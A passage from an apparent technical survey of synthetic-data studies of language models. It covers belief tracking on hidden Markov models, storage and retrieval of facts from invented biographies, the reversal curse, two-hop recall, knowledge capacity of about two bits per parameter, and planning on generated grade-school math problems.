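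The models did not fully use this information. Predictions from Qwen3.5-9B were typically only as accurate as those of an ideal predictor given only the last three to five letters. For most models and HMMs, a decoder trained on intermediate layers predicted better than the model's own output. The HMMs were selected because the models could predict them well, so the results may not hold for HMMs in general.

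### Where recurrent networks do better

The belief update suits a recurrent network, which can apply the same operation after every symbol. On GINC, LSTMs with 28 million parameters beat 16-layer transformers with 115 million. With 64 examples of 10 tokens each, Xie and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Vocabulary size | 16-layer transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 95.8% |
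| 150 | 98.1% | 99.2% |

The gap was largest with the smallest vocabulary, where tokens carry the least information about the hidden state. The LSTM's validation loss was slightly *higher* than the transformer's in all three cases. Prompts are improbable under the training distribution, so a model's loss on ordinary documents is a poor predictor of how it handles prompts.

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (2025) that Mamba models, which carry a compressed memory forward, outperformed a transformer on hidden Markov models (HMMs) that were not in the training data. According to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), Jiachen Hu and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers may learn certain HMMs less effectively than recurrent networks.

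A likely reason is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, whereas a recurrent network performs one update per symbol, however long the text. Because the updates are matrix products, a transformer can combine them in pairs. The number of layers needed for exact tracking therefore grows at most with the logarithm of the text's length, though training may not find this solution.

Other comparisons favor transformers. They did better on RegBench, and in the 2025 experiments by Dai and colleagues, a two-layer transformer trained on HMM data did better than an LSTM, though both results were unstable and averaged over only 16 samples. Part of the disagreement arises because the tasks require different things. On RegBench, a model gains most by finding earlier matches in the prompt, which attention does directly. On GINC, it can store the rules in its weights and must infer the hidden state.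 This difference does not explain Elmoznino and colleagues' result, where Mamba did better even though the models also had to infer new rules from the prompt.

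## When a fact in a synthetic biography can be retrieved

A model can learn a grammar's rules or infer a hidden state from regularities in the text, but it can't work out an invented person's birth date that way. It has to store the date in its weights during training and retrieve it when asked. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can store such a fact without being able to retrieve it.

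### The biographies and the test

The bioS dataset covers 100,000 invented people with unique names. Each person has six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The generator draws the first five independently and at random, so knowing one does not help predict another. It chooses from 300 universities and 100 majors, for example. The work city is always the location of the employer's headquarters. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and the generator chooses the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and refers to her as "she" from then on.

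Allen-Zhu and Li trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on six questions about each of 50,000 people, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?", and asked the same questions about the other 50,000. The model can learn what the questions look like from fine-tuning, but it can learn the answers about the second group only from the biographies.

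With one biography per person, always in the same order, the average accuracy was 9.7%. The model had memorized the text, since it predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies more than 99% of the time. It could also learn the answers for the first group almost perfectly. But for the second group, it got only 33% of birth dates right and did poorly on the other attributes. A model with 682 million parameters and 1,350 exposures per person failed too. (An *exposure* is one appearance of a given fact in training, in any wording.)

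The remedy was *knowledge augmentation*, which means stating the same fact in several wordings or sentence orders during pretraining:

| Biographies per person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling helps only if each person appears in several orders. When every person had one biography in a random order, accuracy was 4.4%.

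### Where the model stores a fact

In a fixed-order biography, the employer comes after the name, birth date, birth city, university and major. Various combinations of these details identify the person, so the model can predict the employer without linking it to the name alone, but a question gives only the name.

To test this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes, with a small adjustment to the input embeddings, to predict each attribute from different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, it was right 99.9% of the time before any attribute had appeared. Repeating the person's full name in every sentence of the fixed biography raised this early accuracy to 53%.

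Other probes received only the person's name, and their accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions after fine-tuning. Low probe scores alone would be weak evidence, but here fine-tuning also failed to recover the facts.

Training a masked model like BERT did not solve the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li's model did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes. In a birth city such as "Bellevue, WA", the model can use one part to help predict the other, without using the person's name. It cannot do this for birth dates, whose month, day and year are independent, or for the many majors that are single words.

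### Adding questions or celebrities to pretraining

In *mixed training*, Allen-Zhu and Li included the questions about the first group in pretraining. Accuracy on the second group rose to 86.6%, even with one fixed biography per person. The model first learned the answers for the first group, which helped it memorize that group's biographies. It began to answer questions about the second group only after memorizing their biographies, which happened later. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who learns from past exam questions and then looks for the answers in the textbook. Questions made up 80% of the training entries, and accuracy was lower with a smaller share.

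Augmenting some people's biographies also helps a model answer questions about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. On more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes showed that the model now linked the other people's attributes more directly to their names. Replacing the celebrity biographies with text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the added text has to resemble the original biographies.

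### The stages of learning facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked this process during training in *How do language models learn facts?* They changed the biographies so that the full name and the type of attribute always come before the attribute itself. Every prediction of an attribute therefore tests recall, which they can measure without fine-tuning. The model sees a new biography each time a person comes up in training, and the test biographies use templates it has not seen for that person.

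A model that has learned how common each attribute is, but nothing about individuals, has a loss equal to the entropy of the attributes. For 100 equally likely majors, this is $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits. The models reached this "no knowledge" loss quickly, stayed there for a long time, and then began to learn facts about individuals. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

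Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to missing attention patterns. When the model recalls a fact, an early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token, feedforward layers look up the person's attributes, and a later attention layer fetches the right one. Until the last step works, the error in predicting an attribute sends little useful signal back to the name. To test this, the team saved a model's attention patterns at different points in training and made new models use them from the start. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained network, probably because they directed attention to the type of attribute and too little to the name.

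Uneven exposure shortens the plateau because the model can develop these attention patterns on the people it sees most often, but it slows the later learning of facts about people who appear rarely. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the person at rank $r$ proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$ and varied $\alpha$ to change how unequal the exposure was. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked even better. This partly explains why celebrities help, although Allen-Zhu and Li's effect may be larger because their other people had only one biography each.

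As the models learned facts about people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it. The best prediction for a person not in the data is the overall distribution of attributes, but the models favored particular values. They were still less confident about these people than about those in the training data, so their probabilities partly distinguished the two groups.

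Fine-tuning a model on new people made its accuracy on the original people collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Including old biographies in the fine-tuning data reduced the lasting loss but did not prevent the initial drop. The new facts probably overwrite old ones in the feedforward layers, since the attention patterns remained stable and a small feedforward network with no attention showed the same behavior.

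### Using a fact without writing it down

A model that can give a person's birth date may still fail to use it in a simple calculation. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li started with models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. These models could retrieve nearly every birth date and major. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions that required one step beyond retrieval. For questions about majors, they gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary score from 0 to 99.

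Some models learned to answer immediately. Others were also trained on examples that state the relevant attribute first, such as "October" before the answer to whether someone's birth month is even. The table shows accuracy on new people after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 others:

| Task | Chance | Immediate answer | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
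| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Remainder when the major's score is divided by 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Which of two majors has the higher score? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference between two majors' scores | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The last column shows that the models could learn the scores and do the calculation. They had trouble combining recall and calculation without writing down the attribute. Even the first task, which only requires sorting 12 months into two groups, was hard to learn this way. After training on 10,000 people, the models answered it correctly 75.9% of the time.

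Practice writing out attributes before answering hardly improved immediate answers. Models with this practice scored 34.2% on the remainder task and 55.0% on comparing majors when they had to answer at once. Some models could also give a full birth date but not the year alone, which came after the month and day in the training text. These results concern facts stored in the weights, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that models can often do similar steps without writing them out when the numbers are in the prompt.

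### Searching in reverse

Allen-Zhu and Li also gave models a person's attributes and asked for the name. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for the first name. Neither knowledge augmentation nor mixed training helped. Accuracy improved only when some attributes came before the name in the pretraining biographies.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same failure at about the same time. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts put the name first and thirty put the description first, each in 30 wordings. When the description came first in training, the largest model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it almost never could, and it gave the correct name no higher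 probability than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders, to show that such sentences are reversible, did not help.

The team saw a similar asymmetry in GPT-4's answers about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the team did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. When a fact was in the prompt, GPT-4 could reverse it easily.

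The training objective may be the reason, since a sentence with A before B trains the model to predict B from A, but not A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, training only on forward facts leaves every candidate name with the same score in the reverse direction.

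A fair test of reversal also needs a reversed statement that is true. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence does not always produce one. The reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice", so "husband" has to change to "wife" as well.

### Ways to mitigate the reversal curse

The most direct solution is to train on the text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) added a copy of each training text with its word order reversed, keeping the original order within names and other entities. On bioS, this raised accuracy at recovering a full name from 0% to 99.0% when the model was given all six attributes, but accuracy stayed at 0% when it was given only the birth date. In a reversed biography, the name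 comes after all the attributes, so the model learns to predict the name from all of them together, just as it learns to predict the employer from everything before it in a fixed-order biography.

Gains were much smaller on real facts. The team pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models with equal compute and asked them to name a celebrity given a parent's name. Reverse training raised accuracy from 0.9% to 3.6% with one attempt, and from 3.9% to 10.4% with ten.

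Training a model to fill in masked words can also help, because the model sometimes has to predict the earlier name from the later one. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned BERT in this way on Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities and got 86.4% accuracy on reversed questions. A model trained to predict each next token of the text after seeing a partly masked copy of it reached 45.0%. Both scores fell to zero when training never masked the name that answers the reversed question.

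This success contradicts Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that models like BERT cannot reduce the problem, although the BERT model here had already learned from ordinary text. The models seem to store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal representations of the two were far apart, and they found no consistent step from one to the other with linear probes, though these could have missed a nonlinear connection.

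Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on statements about 100 invented couples, without using reversed facts. The statements included "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model then correctly answered about 50% of questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none after training only on statements naming the husbands.

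Replacing the second statement with "The name of Alice is Alice" eliminated the method's gain. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number, but only 10% with three-token names. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name after "wife of", so it answered that Bob's wife is Bob. Next-token training can sometimes produce reversal without reversed examples, but these results don't yet show that it can do so reliably.

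### Combining two stored facts

Some questions require a model to recall two facts from its weights. To say where Russ's spouse was born, it must first recall the spouse, called the *bridge*, and then the spouse's birthplace. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts of this kind and on two-hop questions about some of the people. For the remaining people, the models could recall each fact separately and usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they answered immediately.

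A transformer can combine two facts through a bridge only if it looks up the second fact in a later layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues tried to ensure this by training early layers on the first facts and later layers on the second, but the models still failed to combine them. The models succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact, such as a person's favorite programming language, with a real one from pretraining, such as who created that language.

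Putting the facts in the prompt is not always enough for a model to infer the answer. In 2026, Allen-Zhu ran a larger version of the test in which models infer one person's birth year from another's. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of natural text, chose the right year only about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Small models can learn to combine facts stored in their weights if they are trained on enough examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2 from scratch on profiles of 500 invented people with 20 relations each. After training on half of the 40,000 possible two-hop questions, the model answered new ones with 99.9% accuracy. Three-hop questions required 10 times as many training examples, and four-hop questions required 100 times as many. The main cause of this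 increase was the number of possible combinations of relations. When the first two relations were always the same, four-hop questions needed no more examples than two-hop questions.

These results are consistent with the failures of the larger models. When half of all two-hop questions are in the training data, nearly every bridge in the test would already have served as a bridge in a training question. Balesni and colleagues instead tested their models on people who had not appeared in any two-hop training question. A standard transformer uses different weights in each layer, so it may need a second copy of a fact in its later layers. Training on two-hop questions creates this copy only for the facts those questions use.

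*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) found support for this explanation by measuring how much information models of different sizes could store. Models seemed to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once when they wrote out the steps. But the paper's probes did not find the second copy.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested whether using the same layers twice helps, as it should if duplicate storage is the problem. Their models learned individual facts about two separate groups of 500 entities but saw two-hop questions about only one group. On two-hop questions about the other group, a standard transformer, a *looped* transformer that runs its layers twice, and an earlier improved looped design all scored at most 1.2%.

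Zhang and Chen then built a looped model that passes the bridge to the second run as an ordinary token embedding, the form in which it appears in single facts. When trained to predict only the final answers, the model reached 98 to 100% accuracy on the unseen group, and its accuracy stayed high. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy peaked at an average of 78% across six random seeds and then declined. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts separately, but it increasingly failed to use the bridge to look up the second one.

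## How many bits of fact a model can store

To test whether a model stores a fact twice, researchers need to measure how much it stores. Allen-Zhu and Li provided a way to do this in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), using the bioS biographies, whose information content they could calculate exactly.

### The bits in a set of facts

The *bit complexity* of a set of facts is the smallest number of bits that can describe it to someone who knows how the generator works but not what it chose. Picking one of $n$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so one person in bioS takes:

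| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The work city adds nothing, because it follows from the employer.

Names carry information too. The generator can produce 160 million names, and a dataset might use 100,000 of them. A model that has learned the list can give each name on it a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 160 million. This is 1,600 times higher, which corresponds to $\log_2 1600\approx 10.6$ bits per name. Adding the name brings the total to about 58.2 bits per person, or about 5.8 million bits for the whole dataset. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 2.9 million parameters to store it.

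### Credit for partial knowledge

A trained model may know some facts only roughly, so Allen-Zhu and Li compute the stored bits from its loss. Their *capacity ratio* is

$$R=\frac{N\,(\log_2 N_0-\ell_{\text{name}})+N\,(\log_2 S_0-\ell_{\text{value}})}{P}$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names, $S_0$ the number of possible attribute combinations and $P$ the number of parameters. The two losses are in bits. Each is a sum over the tokens of a person's name or attribute values, and the other words in the biography don't count. If a model gives the correct major a probability of 1/4, its loss on that major is 2 bits, so it earns 4.64 of the 6.64 bits available.

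Ignoring small terms, the numerator is also a lower bound on the number of bits in the weights. The proof is a counting argument. A model with $P$ eight-bit parameters has only $2^{8P}$ possible settings, too few to fit every possible dataset if $R$ is above 8. The bound holds on average over random datasets but not for one fixed dataset, because a programmer could write that dataset into the model's code without using any parameters.

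### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters on 10,000 to 10 million biographies. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Near-perfect recall required slightly more parameters, about one for every 1.8 bits, or 3.2 million in the example above. Capacity also stayed near 2 bits per parameter when they varied the number of attributes, the length of the values and the number of possible values.

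The ratio was only slightly lower when the biographies had a single fixed wording, so it also includes facts that a model has stored but cannot retrieve. With varied wording, fine-tuned models could retrieve most of the facts they had stored.

After only 100 exposures, the ratio fell to about 1. Differences between designs also became larger:

| Design | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
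| GPT-2 with rotary encodings | about 2 | about 1 |
| LLaMA and Mistral | about the same | 1.3 times lower |
| GPT-2 with feedforward networks a quarter of the size | about the same | about the same |
| GPT-2 without feedforward networks | about the same | more than 1.5 times lower |
| GPT-2 with 32 experts per layer | 1.3 times lower | 1.5 times lower |

LLaMA and Mistral use *gated* feedforward networks, which multiply two transformed copies of their input. Replacing these with ordinary feedforward networks removed most of LLaMA's disadvantage. Gated networks can store as much information, but they are harder to train and so learn facts more slowly. Allen-Zhu later based a task called Capo on the capacity ratio, to compare architectures.

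In a *mixture of experts*, each layer has many small feedforward networks and sends each token to only one or a few of them. The 32-expert models used 8.8% of their parameters for any one token, yet they stored nearly as many bits of fact per parameter as ordinary models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on natural text. A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count predicted its accuracy on obscure facts better than the number of parameters it uses per token ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41).

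Allen-Zhu and Li also *quantized* their trained models, rounding the weights to fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on how much the models could store, so they stored about a quarter of the theoretical maximum for 8-bit weights. Going to 4 bits cut capacity by more than half, to about 0.7 bits per parameter. They tried only one quantization method, applied after training, and a model trained with 4-bit weights from the start might do better.

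### Junk data and source tags

In these experiments, the training data contained nothing but the biographies. To imitate a web corpus, Allen-Zhu and Li then took only one token in eight from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. The table compares the capacity for the useful facts with the result for 100 exposures and no junk:

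| Other 7/8 of the tokens | Exposures to useful facts | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 20 times lower |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | unchanged |
| 100 million people, with a tag on useful text | 100 | 2 times lower |
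| 100 million people, with a tag on useful text | 300 | unchanged |

The tag was a special token at the start of every useful biography, much like putting "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia article. The model got no explanation of the tag, so it must have learned during training that facts after the tag come up again.

The effect may be smaller on real text, because the junk here had the same format as the useful biographies, whereas a Wikipedia article already looks different from a product page. Source tags still seem to help on real text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the domain name before each web document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the rest, so the finished model works without tags. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores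 of an ordinary run on 100 billion, while tags for topic or quality did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other tags can also help if they are detailed enough.

Tags can also make a model worse at working out the kind of text from only a few words. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested tags on invented grammars and found that they improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones. None of these four studies measures stored bits, so they are better evidence for using tags than for the 20-fold and 2-fold figures.

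### Why random strings give a higher figure

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) reported a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. To calculate how many bits a model had memorized, they subtracted its total loss on the training strings from the strings' total entropy. This number rose with dataset size up to a ceiling, which they took as the model's capacity. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

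The random-string figure measures how much arbitrary text a model can memorize when it sees all the preceding tokens, while the biography figure counts only names and attributes, which the model must produce in sentences whose wording and order keep changing. Morris and colleagues say the biography figure, the lower of the two, was estimated through quantization, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from losses, as the random-string study did.

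The ratio stayed near 2 bits per parameter across a 500-fold range of model sizes. This is evidence against the possible explanation that a model trained on biographies also has to store the sentence templates and the lists of universities and cities, which aren't counted. These take up a fixed amount of capacity, so if they were the reason, the ratio should have risen as models grew.

Another possible explanation is training time, since the random-string models saw many of their strings far more than 1,000 times. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, provide some evidence against this. They trained small transformers on random facts of the form (subject, relation, object) for up to 40,000 exposures, but got only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets. However, they required perfect recall of every fact, which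 lowers the figure. None of the three studies isolates the cause. A fact may take more capacity to store than a piece of random text because the model has to link it to a name, but nobody has shown this using the same models and training for both.

Basareh and colleagues also report that capacity grows exponentially with the length of a model's vectors, which seems to contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter. The result leaves out the embedding table, which has one vector for each entity and so grows with the dataset. In their largest experiment, the table made up 99% of the model, with 4,617 parameters outside it. The model memorized 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. Storing them all outside the table would take about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so the table must store most of the information.

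### Facts that are too rare to be worth storing

Web text, unlike junk biographies, contains things a model can usefully learn, and learning them takes up capacity that could otherwise store facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies into a web corpus and found sharp thresholds. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when these made up 25% of the tokens or less, and accuracy began to rise only above about 30%. For models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero when biographies made up 30% of the tokens to 80% when they made up 40%.

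More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. It had enough capacity to store them. If the biographies were as varied as those in bioS, they would take about 18 million bits, and the model's 70 million parameters could hold 140 million.

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by asking how a model of limited capacity $M$ should use its last bit. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity as $C+AM^{-\alpha}$. Spending one more bit on web text then lowers the loss by about $A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$, while spending it on a fact lowers the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency $f$ in the training data. The fact is worth storing only if, roughly,

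$$f>A\alpha\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Larger models gain less from another bit of web text, so they can learn rarer facts. The measured loss curve predicted that the rarity of learnable facts would grow with model size to the power 1.283. The experiments gave an exponent of 1.152, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

This suggests why extra exposures helped the model learn the useful facts when they were mixed with junk but not when they were mixed with web text. Training on random junk produces almost no lasting reduction in loss, so the junk slows learning without taking up much capacity. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) gives another explanation for such thresholds, which is that when the share of relevant data is low, all the parts of a circuit are too unlikely to form together. Dong tested this on attention circuits, not on stored facts.

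The capacity explanation suggests that a model can learn more facts if some are removed from its training data. If biographies keep the same share of the data, each remaining one appears more often. In one experiment, discarding 44% of the biographies raised the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model on the full set from almost zero to about 40%, while discarding 37.5% left it near zero. Adding short versions of the facts also helps, because they take fewer tokens to repeat. On real Wikipedia biographies, adding short versions increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

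Models trained on natural text show signs of the same trade-off. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training data. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects, and the relationship between model size and subject popularity roughly followed a power law. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) models factual recall as a function of both model size and topic frequency. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) uses the idea of divided capacity to predict loss on different data mixtures.

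### Could a 7B model hold Wikipedia?

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at 16 billion at most, which allows about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, a figure they did not measure.

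The estimate also extends the 2-bit rule to a model 14 times larger than any trained in the study, and it assumes 1,000 exposures to every fact. Repeating the books and articles 1,000 times would take about 20 trillion words, although common facts also appear in many other places. With 100 exposures, the capacity would be only 7 billion bits. The model would also have to use nearly all its capacity for these facts, whereas Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the training tokens of OLMo 2, a recent family of open models. A 7-billion-parameter model might be able to store all this knowledge, but it probably would not learn all of it through ordinary pretraining.

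Bit complexity is also a minimum, and models may use more space than they need. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models on facts about real companies. Models trained on each fact in both directions memorized no more than models trained on some facts in one direction and unrelated facts in the other. The same was true of facts that the model could have derived from others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. Models saved space only when attributes of the same company were closely related, such as its type and the code for that type.

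Lu and colleagues estimate that memorizing the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. That is about 67 parameters per fact, compared with about 12 per attribute for the bioS biographies at 100 exposures. Wikidata's values are often longer and more varied, which may explain part of the difference. This estimate is also an extrapolation from models of at most 0.5 billion parameters. Bojie Li found that even an existing model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work if the scientist had 10 to 50 citations.

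## How models solve generated grade-school math problems

A grade-school word problem states the facts needed to solve it, so a model does not need to have stored them. The model has to work out which quantities the answer depends on and compute them in a suitable order. GSM8K, the best-known collection of such problems, has only about 8,500, too few to train a model from scratch. In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu instead used iGSM, a generator they wrote that produces unlimited problems with solutions a program can check.

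### Building a problem

The generator starts from lists of items in nested categories. One set of categories is schools, classrooms, backpacks and stationery, with about 100 items in each. For each problem, the generator picks a few items and draws a *structure graph* showing which items contain others. In one short example, Riverview High has dance studios and film studios, while Central High has only film studios. Dance studios contain school daypacks, and film studios contain both school daypacks and messenger backpacks.

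Each link in this graph stands for a number, such as the number of school daypacks in each film studio. A second graph, the *dependency graph*, determines how to calculate these numbers. Each number depends on up to four things, which can be other quantities or a random constant. The generator writes one sentence per link, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. In the example, the question is how many backpacks Central High has, and the solution goes through six quantities:

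| Quantity | Rule | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| School daypacks in each dance studio | 17 | 17 |
| Messenger backpacks in each film studio | 13 | 13 |
| Film studios in Central High | Sum of the two numbers above | 17 + 13 = 7 |
| School daypacks in each film studio | 12 more than the sum of the two numbers above | 13 + 7 = 20, then 12 + 20 = 9 |
| Backpacks in each film studio | School daypacks plus messenger backpacks | 9 + 13 = 22 |
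| Backpacks in Central High | Film studios times backpacks in each | 7 × 22 = 16 |

All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept, so 17 + 13 gives 7 instead of 30. This keeps the numbers small, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from faulty reasoning than from faulty arithmetic.

The problem includes the first four rules, but a model has to learn the last two from many problems: daypacks and messenger backpacks are both backpacks, and a school's total is the number of studios times the number of backpacks in each. The problem also includes two sentences about Riverview High that don't affect the answer, so the solution leaves them out.

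In the training text, each step of a solution names a quantity, gives it a random letter and then computes it. For example, one step begins "Define Central High's Film Studio as B". The steps can come in any order, as long as each quantity appears after the ones it depends on.

### Difficulty and memorized templates

Two settings control how hard a problem is. The first, *op*, is the number of operations in the solution, where setting a value, copying one or combining two numbers each counts as one. The second, *ip*, is the number of quantities that the problem states directly. The school example has an op of 7 and an ip of 6. The generator makes two main datasets:

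| Dataset | Largest ip | Operations in training | Operations in the harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM-med | 20 | up to 15 | 20–23 |
| iGSM-hard | 28 | up to 21 | 28–32 |

A model might solve these problems by memorizing *solution templates*, the patterns that remain after removing names and numbers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues estimate that problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion templates, far more than a model with about 100 million parameters could store. They also used a hash function to assign each template a number from 0 to 22, trained only on problems whose templates were numbered below 17, and tested on the rest, so no test problem shared a template with a training problem.

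### Solving longer problems than those in training

The team trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 with rotary position encodings on each dataset. They counted a solution as correct only if a program confirmed every step as well as the answer. On new problems of the same lengths as those in training, the models got at least 99% right. The iGSM-hard model, trained on problems with at most 21 operations, still solved 96% of problems with 28 operations and 84% of those with 32.

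These solutions are at most about one and a half times as long as the longest in training, a much smaller jump than the eightfold increase in length at which transformers failed on bounded bracket languages. Each written step is also short and similar to steps in the training data, so a longer problem mostly needs more of them. Similarly, in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a model trained mainly on natural text solved an 11-operation problem when its iGSM training problems had at most 10 operations.

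The models' solutions were also nearly as short as possible. On ordinary test problems, the average number of unnecessary operations rounded to zero. A model could get the right answer by computing every quantity as soon as it has the values to do so, but in the school example it would then compute the number of film studios in Riverview High, which the answer doesn't require. To skip that step, the model must somehow identify which quantities it needs before it gets to them.

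### Probing for a plan

To look for such a plan, Allen-Zhu and colleagues cut off the text at a chosen point, added the name of a quantity and trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations, much as in the biography experiments. When the text ended between the question and the solution, the probe predicted whether the answer depended on the named quantity with 99.6% accuracy for problems with 21 operations and 95.5% for those with 32. During the solution, another probe identified with about 99% accuracy which quantities were ready to compute. Probes on the trained model were clearly more accurate than the same probes on an untrained network, except on the hardest problems.

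One probe tried to predict from the model's internal states, at the end of the problem and before any question, whether one quantity depends on another. It was about 99% accurate for both dependent and independent pairs, and just as accurate for quantities that the later question did not need, which the training solutions never compute. The team thinks this may be the first evidence that a language model can learn a skill its training data does not require.

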